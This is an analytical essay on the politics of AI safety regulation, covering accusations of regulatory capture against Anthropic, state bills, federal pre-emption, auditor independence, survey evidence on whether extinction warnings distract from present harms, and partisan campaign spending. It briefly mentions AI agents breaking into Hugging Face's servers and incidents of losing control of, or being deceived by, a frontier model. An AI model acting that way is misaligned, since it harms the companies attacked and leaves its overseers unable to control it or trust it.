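In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

He repeated the charge in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). (The DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences.) Sacks predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints. On the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's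 only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not addressed it. This second-hand remark is the closest thing to evidence of a private plan, and it is much weaker than the memos that exposed the tobacco companies.

LeCun is mainly worried that regulation would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Late in 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder reported that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open competitors. He was then still at Meta, which had released open-weight models, so he too had a commercial interest. In an interview with the CFA Institute (2026),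 he argued for regulating the uses of AI but not research, because otherwise "you create regulatory capture by big tech".

Anthropic's fullest answer came a week after Sacks's first post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that California's SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a good reason not to harm companies that buy Claude, but it doesn't apply to companies training a rival to it. The exemption is better evidence against the charge of regulatory capture because it covers both kinds of company.

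In August 2026 Amodei went further and said Anthropic had tried to make proposals that would slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Kahn mostly sides with him, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants although big chains find food-safety rules easier to follow. The comparison is imperfect, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. But if the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out, a safety audit adds little to the barrier.

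LeCun's objection still applies if small companies are exempt. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, or repair its safeguards, once other people have copies. Amodei cites this as a reason such models are harder to keep safe, but their supporters value it because it prevents any company from controlling who uses them. No open developer, whatever its size, could therefore meet a rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The rule may therefore benefit Anthropic even if the danger is real.

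### What the companies did when legislators wrote bills

If large developers wanted regulation in order to burden small ones, they should have supported strict bills and resisted exemptions. Their record on four state bills mostly doesn't fit that pattern.

| Bill | Developers covered | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Opposed | Cautious support after amendments | Governor vetoed it |
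| California SB 53 (2025) | Those above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Did not endorse | Supported | Governor signed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Those with revenue above $500 million | Supported | Supported | Legislature passed it |
| California SB 813 (2026) | None, because it is voluntary | Supported | Supported | Governor signed it |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the four. It would have set up a state board for frontier models, required safety testing before release and held developers accountable for harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and according to The Hill, several prominent California Democrats in Congress also raised concerns. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic helped influence the amendments, and that Amodei then told the governor the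 bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". A year later he told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill because precise mandatory tests would soon have been outdated. Anthropic did help shape the bill, but its stated worry that the bill was too rigid is some evidence against the claim that it wanted to burden its rivals with compliance work.

The industry had more success in weakening SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes that the bill's author made "to address opposition concerns". He dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, still opposed the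 bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless it changed further. The analysis does not identify which group wanted each change.

A less noticed change narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Losing control of a frontier model now counts only if it causes death or injury or if the case qualifies under another heading. If an agent broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, its developer would have to report this only if the damage was catastrophic (more than $1 billion) or if the model had deceived the developer in a way that seriously raised the risk of catastrophe. The industry thus obtained a law under which the state may never learn of incidents like the ones in 2026.

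Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, according to The Decoder, which also mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats against the bill's supporters. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, Fortune (2025) reported. In an August 2025 letter, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged the governor to avoid rules that might drive start-ups out of California, although SB 53 spared nearly all start-ups. AI News notes that the letter did not name SB 53, and that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage".

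A critic of Anthropic could reply that SB 53 demanded little of the company, since it already had a written safety policy and the law mainly made its competitors publish theirs. That is a fair point, and a company does gain when the law obliges competitors to adopt its practices. But the advantage here would be over OpenAI, Google and other very large firms, whereas Sacks had accused Anthropic of harming start-ups.

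By 2026 OpenAI had joined Anthropic in supporting state legislation. The same committee's *SB 813* (2026) reports that both companies backed Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Several trade associations were meanwhile opposing SB 813, a Californian framework under which independent organisations would assess AI systems. California's Chamber of Commerce objected to an early draft that had a seven-member commission set standards, arguing that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

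The version that became law is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law provides for working groups in which interested parties can help identify safety standards, so large companies could still influence the tests. OpenAI announced its support hours before the signing, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Anthropic had already endorsed the bill.

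A voluntary audit can still put small companies at a disadvantage if customers start to insist on it. A hospital might refuse to buy from a developer without a certificate, even if the law exempts that developer. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, suspects that the largest companies are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times. One test of his theory would be whether small developers lose contracts for lack of an audit, although SB 813 doesn't take effect until January 2027.

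Amodei's own proposal comes closer to what Sacks fears. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, he called for rules modelled on those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing of models above a computing threshold. The government could block the release of a model that failed. This would burden developers much more than publishing a safety plan, and delays could hurt a new competitor more than an established one. He would limit the tests to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate those risks.

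In Europe, too, large companies have mostly tried to lighten the rules. The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on those presumed to pose "systemic risk", chiefly models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It exempts many smaller open-source models from some of the paperwork. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose systems out of the Act's high-risk category. The French start-up Mistral also lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models. When the EU published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies comply, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and Meta refused.

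### The campaign to override state laws

Regulatory capture can also mean getting weaker rules, which Sacks's version of the charge leaves out. Much of the industry wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, meaning override them with a federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (May 2026) reported that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for this. The Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic had opposed the ban because it offered no federal rules in exchange, but Amodei has long preferred a single national standard.

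The fixed-cost argument gives the industry some support here, because following dozens of different state laws takes lawyers, and a small company can afford fewer of them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It also claims that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

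Whether pre-emption amounts to capture depends on what replaces the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years, while leaving states free to regulate its use. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would not have satisfied an industry that wanted only to escape regulation.

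In July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations. It would have stopped states from adding their own substantive duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that made the federal duties a minimum and let stricter state laws survive, so the trade groups were no longer getting the outcome they had lobbied for.

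### Who chooses the auditors

Conrad Stosz's complaint that the companies are choosing their own evaluators is more specific than Sacks's charge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he used to lead, already tests some frontier models and is equipped to do more, but he says the companies aren't asking it to. His current employer, Transluce, has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he has some stake in who does this work. But a larger role for the government centre would, if anything, take business from groups like his.

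Financial regulators learned long ago that an auditor has a reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays it. The June draft tried to address this by having the federal centre license auditors and set conflict-of-interest rules. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer picks the auditor, who must disclose any conflicts and sign the results. Anthropic's policy proposal would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, let them publish their conclusions, and explore paying them from public or pooled funds. If Anthropic accepted those terms for the evaluators it has promised to bring in voluntarily, that would answer much of Stosz's complaint.

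The trade associations also object that hardly anyone is qualified to do the audits. They have a point, since there are still no universal standards for testing the safety of AI. But few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to buy an audit. California legislators had proposed several bills requiring independent audits of AI, and none had been enacted as of July 2026.

### The argument that talk of extinction distracts

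Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that "the real danger is not in the future" but in present job losses, expanding surveillance and growing concentrations of power, Daily Sabah reports. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were "once again" discussing existential risk at the expense of present dangers, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Her main example was military AI, which she said armed forces already use to kill people. James O'Sullivan makes a similar case in his Noema essay on the politics of superintelligence.

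Some versions of the argument also suggest a motive. An essay in Undark proposes that warning about a hypothetical threat requires "far less sacrifice" from AI companies than dealing with the immediate harms and costs of their products. That may well be true, but whether a warning is sincere doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives a more useful account of how distraction might work in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, because it can be checked against what governments did. He writes that policymakers could in theory deal with present and future risks together, but in practice limited attention and political capital force them to choose. His main example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, as OpenAI and others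 had lobbied for, so they did not cover products already on sale. When Sam Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licences for advanced AI but said they were "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy thought Altman had brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

His examples show how the capture and distraction arguments could both be right. A company might welcome strict rules on models that do not exist yet, knowing that few competitors could ever build them. It could then use its reputation for candour to avoid rules on the models it sells now. The companies' behaviour in 2023 was consistent with this explanation, but the explanation became harder to defend in 2026, when both companies supported audits of developers already in business.

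Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. The Hugging Face attack was an ordinary crime against a company, and people who fear losing control of AI cite it as evidence of that risk. A law requiring developers to report such attacks would address both concerns.

### What Hoes and Gilardi found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the platform Prolific and balanced by gender and ideology. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American respondents. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

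Each respondent saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject. Respondents then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

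The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi corrected their p-values because testing many hypotheses would otherwise produce too many false positives. A corrected value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

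| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
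| Significance if they occurred (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Significance if they occurred (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so if the headlines had any effect, they usually made people slightly more worried about present harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. A fall would be expected if reading about extinction makes job losses seem less important. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is possible. However, the third study had no British respondents, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

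In the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The experiments measured the effect of five headlines in a single survey. A person who hears about extinction every week for three years might react differently. The respondents had signed up to take surveys, and they took part before the agent incidents of 2026.

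### Where legislators and newsrooms spend their time

Whittaker and Shoker could accept all of these results and keep their argument, because it is mainly about what institutions do. A person can worry about both extinction and surveillance, but a legislative committee has limited time, and a hearing on extinction can delay one on surveillance. The experiments also compared people who read alarming headlines with people who read none. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring tool, which readers then don't see.

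Some evidence from 2023 supports the distraction argument. Besides the White House commitments, O'Shaughnessy cites Britain's plans for a global summit on AI "safety", which gave less prominence to privacy, labour and human rights. He also warns that governments tend to take fears of superintelligence to security forums, such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups are absent. *Nature*'s editors complained that year about talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* is a response to their editorial.

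State legislatures have shown little sign of neglecting present harms since then. The surge of state AI bills has covered algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 covering AI in employment and services for young people. In California, the Assembly committee that considered SB 53 and SB 813 also handled bills on automated decisions, bias in health care and chatbots that talk to children. Some of those bills failed or lost their audit requirements, but nothing suggests that fear of catastrophe was the reason. This activity doesn't disprove the distraction claim, because legislatures might have done more if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

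Congress provides a better example of present concerns losing out, though through bargaining rather than distraction. The June 2026 draft offered federal audits for catastrophic risk in exchange for a freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Legislators who worry about catastrophe might accept such a deal, and the people whom the state laws protect would then lose some protection, even if nobody had forgotten about them.

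There is less evidence on newsrooms. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the claim that alarming coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but this does not show what the coverage replaced. A researcher could count stories about bias, surveillance and labour before and after a prominent warning, such as the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare the change with coverage of another technology over the same weeks. If AI stories of every kind increased, the warning probably brought attention to present harms as well. If stories about present harms declined while the total number of AI stories stayed the same, Whittaker and Shoker would have evidence that the survey experiments could not provide.

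## How party leaders and campaign money took sides in the United States

The debate over AI safety had been growing more partisan for nearly three years when President Trump called the danger of AI a Democratic hoax in September 2026. Politicians had tied AI safety to President Biden, argued that it conflicted with economic growth and the race with China, and blamed it on a group they disliked. The government had also fallen out with Anthropic, the company that warns about AI most often.

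### How AI safety acquired party labels

A policy can become partisan because of who signed it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Little in that requirement is inherently left-wing or right-wing, but the Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. According to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he did not issue a fuller AI order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later. The repeal is good evidence that Republican leaders associated AI oversight with Biden, but weaker evidence of what they thought about the risk, because Trump was undoing much of what Biden had signed.

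The administration then gave its supporters a competing goal. It published a 23-page AI Action Plan in July 2025, and in March 2026 sent Congress a four-page framework for turning its approach into law. Tree of Woe's *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026), a blogger's commentary, explains that a later president could revoke an executive order but not a statute. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, sums up the doctrine as "build faster, regulate less, beat China". People who support that programme can still think AI is dangerous, but once a party treats speed as a patriotic goal, a politician who proposes a safety test has to explain why it is worth falling behind China. In the framework, the administration also asked for some rules, including parental controls and protection against higher household electricity bills from data centres.

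Labeling people who worry about AI makes it easier to reject their arguments without examining them. The usual label is "doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Another target is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. It is associated with AI safety because its donors paid for much of the early research on AI risk. In September 2026 the Defense Department turned an argument about software into one about national loyalty when it posted a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Los Angeles Times, *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*).

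In its dispute with the same department early that year, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Korea Times reports that the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk, and that Anthropic also faced a temporary ban on one of its more advanced models. The dispute was about what armed forces may do with AI, not whether AI might escape human control. But it gave the president's supporters a new reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings, because it put the company at odds with the administration.

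Trump invoked the feud in September, when he claimed that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position, because if an AI company can do bad things that only the government can stop, the government has a reason to watch AI companies.

### The dispute in September 2026

Several leading Democrats took a position before Trump's posts. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon published his warning, former president Barack Obama said at a fundraiser that AI should move to the centre of the Democratic agenda and urged the party to prepare for "a very public conversation". On 11 September Hillary Clinton called AI "too dangerous" for partisanship to paralyse Washington. She proposed a commission that would work as fast as Operation Warp Speed, Trump's first-term vaccine programme, which she called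 the one good thing he did in that term. After Amodei published his essay on 12 September, Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, asked where the president was and suggested that he had "nodded off again".

On 13 September, in Ireland, Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". The next day, on his social network Truth Social, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said he was breaking the hoax that robots would march into cities and get "rid of us all" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). In another post he listed the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was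 being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump repeatedly compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he called the idea of an AI takeover "even wilder" than "the Global Warming Scam" and wrote that "the same people" who had warned about the climate were warning about AI and opposing data centres. He blamed the "AI Hoax" on "Radical Left Dumocrats" in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*.

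The parties had long been divided over climate, so a Republican who accepted the comparison could take a side on AI without learning anything about it. But the comparison was misleading about who was giving the warnings. Elon Musk, for example, had joined the call for a slower pace, and he spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas that year.

Conservative commentators made the same comparison within hours. The National Memo, a site hostile to them, quotes the Fox hosts Sean Hannity, Jesse Watters and Laura Ingraham and the podcaster Ben Shapiro in *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Hannity accused Obama of urging Democrats to "fearmonger AI". The site says they were following Trump, and the timing fits, but people who had mocked climate warnings for years could have thought of the comparison themselves.

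Trump's denial was also narrower than the word "hoax" suggests. His best-known posts were about robots taking over and humanity being destroyed, and they did not dispute that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 15 September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters he thought the president meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Many AI researchers would agree with that forecast, but "hoax" is an odd word for the opposing view because it implies that somebody is lying.

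Vice President JD Vance questioned the companies' motives instead. On 14 September he said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging for regulation, and that it seemed "a little bit" like "a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) notes that he did not name any companies or explain what he thought they hoped to gain. His remark resembles the accusation of regulatory capture, but it can't be checked without those details.

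Later that week Vance compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein and objected to their supposed remedy of "a one world governance structure". His advice was to stop building the monster or else build a defence against it. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) dismisses this as no different in substance from Trump's position. The two positions would probably lead to similar policies, but by suggesting a defence, Vance allowed that the danger might be real rather than a hoax.

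On 16 September Sacks told a Politico event that an "orchestrated media campaign" was trying to "alarm the public". He called it a "fear-mongering playbook" that people had seen "over and over again", according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*.

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee that could subpoena witnesses. Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Clinton's commission would have postponed the choice.

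### The administration's case in its own terms

The administration's case is more substantial than it looks in Trump's posts. It begins with the claim that the government already has enough power. Trump wrote that it has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Sacks more specifically cited product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a harmful product. He argued that AI companies face "massive" legal exposure if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, so they don't need a new government approval system to make them careful.

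Sacks also says that a company worried about its own model can stop. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of Amodei in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He objected to letting AI companies slow down together by suspending antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, because he thinks this would let them form a cartel. Sacks acknowledges that the technology has risks, but he told CBS News that they "can be managed" and that he wanted to "proceed safely".

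The administration and its allies also argue that China would not wait if American companies paused. Sacks said China would "race ahead", and Johnson gave the same reason for opposing a moratorium. Trump made an economic argument, calling AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, bigger than oil or the internet. Vance was open to regulation. He wanted to "regulate smartly", and said that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would last.

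The point about stopping voluntarily is a good one against the companies, since Amodei made his proposed slowdown conditional on everyone else slowing down too. But a company that stops alone leaves its competitors free to carry on. Sacks accepts this reasoning when he argues that America should not pause because China would race ahead, and Anthropic can make the same argument about OpenAI. A law could solve the problem between two American companies, although it could not bind China.

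Liability is a reasonable answer to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim knows what happened and the company responsible can afford to pay. It is less reassuring for a catastrophe, because a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes people fear. The White House has not always supported liability, and in the child-protection part of its March framework it asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

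The argument about China depends on what China would do, and Trump offered poor evidence of that. He wrote that President Xi had "just announced" that China would not stand in the way of AI, but Stan points out that Trump did not say where Xi had announced this. The Los Angeles Times reports that China's spy chief warned the same day that AI development could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country. The warning suggests some willingness to restrain AI, though a government with this fear could control AI output rather than slow development.

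Trump and Sacks also have their own interests. Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 include millions of dollars of purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Days into his second term, Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI venture that OpenAI backed. Sacks is a venture capitalist who has invested in SpaceX, among other companies. Their reassurances therefore warrant the same skepticism as Anthropic's warnings.

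### The evidence for an orchestrated campaign

Sacks's accusation can be partly checked. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that sides with him, gives the timing. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story about Coxon's resignation at 7.46 pm on 8 September, about 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread. Within 15 minutes of the thread, three people who work on AI policy or forecasting had shared it with comments. Two of them belonged to organisations for which a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had recommended grants in 2025.

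Some evidence also suggests that Coxon had professional help. Pirate Wires reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm that has worked with prominent figures in AI safety, had helped him with media appearances. Pirate Wires had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. When a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he replied, "Not at all." Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* relays the report and adds that the report did not challenge Coxon's claims about AI risk.

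Somebody clearly briefed the newspaper in advance, and if Pirate Wires is right, Coxon's denial was misleading. But people who resign in protest usually want attention, and briefing a reporter is an ordinary way to get it. The early sharing is weak evidence of a plot, because people who work on the same subject tend to follow one another. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

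Sacks made a bigger claim when he told CBS News that political actors had "an incentive" to amplify fear in an election season. They did have an incentive, and some Democrats probably acted on it. But an incentive to repeat a warning is not evidence that they arranged it, and none of the evidence about Coxon's publicity involves a political party.

### Where the parties did not divide

The strongest evidence against a clean party split is the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, 14 months before the hoax posts. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so at least 52 of them rejected a measure that much of the AI industry wanted. But senators could vote this way without worrying about catastrophe. Some wanted to protect their states' powers or child safety laws, and even a measure's supporters have little reason to be seen voting for it once it is sure to lose.

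Several Republicans came closer to accepting the risk itself. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk". John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. In the House, the Republican Anna Paulina Luna was working with Sanders, and Jay Obernolte had written his bill on audits with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

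Stephen Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, spoke at the same conference as Sanders in the week of the posts and made a similar case for slowing down. He complained that people who want to slow down are told they are "supporting China". He agreed with Sanders about the danger and with Vance about the companies, and urged Americans not to trust anything AI "oligarchs" say. Senator Ted Cruz wanted Congress to take up the issue but opposed waiving antitrust rules for AI companies. His argument was much like Sacks's: "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't."

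These Republicans did not all want the same thing, and most of them had not voted on anything that would cost the industry money. Johnson controlled which bills reached the House floor, and it was far from clear that he would allow theirs. Their statements are good evidence that Trump had not settled the question for his party, but weaker evidence that Congress was about to act.

Democrats were also divided. According to the Los Angeles Times column, Politico reported that some of the party's strategists were advising candidates to go easy on AI to avoid angering the industry's donors.

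### The White House accord and the new federal post

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Fifteen days earlier, he had said that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but Trump described it as "morally binding".

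Trump also promised to put someone in charge of the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

The accord was a reversal in one respect, because external audits serve little purpose if the danger is imaginary. But Trump had not asked Congress for a law. The accord left safety to the companies and to an official who answers to him, which is close to what he had said AI needed. It made the message less clear for Republicans who look to him for guidance, because they could now cite him both for calling the risk a hoax and for arranging audits to deal with it.

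### Who paid, and what they got

Campaign money divided differently from the politicians' speeches. The largest AI groups in the 2026 elections backed candidates in both parties and disagreed mainly about regulation, especially over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Most worked through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

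Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025, wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It has an affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes this structure and names the biggest donors: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, which does not by itself confirm the larger figure.

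The other side's main group, Public First Action, wants more government oversight. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates whom the AI industry supports.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million. The table lists some of the races that attracted AI money.

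| Candidate and race | Leading the Future | Groups wanting stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York House primary | $8 million against | $15 million for (Public First) | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina House primary | | Over $1.6 million for (Public First) | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | Over $4.1 million for | | Lost |
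| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana House | Over $500,000 for | Over $1 million against (Guardrails Alliance) | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California House | | Over $1 million against (Guardrails Alliance) | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida governor | Over $2 million for | | Won |

The figures come from NDTV Profit, UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Totals for the South Carolina race range from about $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest covers only American Mission, while the highest includes Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future.

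Bores had written New York's AI safety law, and his defeat in June became the industry's best-known success. But Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him, so the race is poor evidence that money decides elections. It may still have frightened other legislators, who could see that writing such a law had led to $8 million in spending against a colleague.

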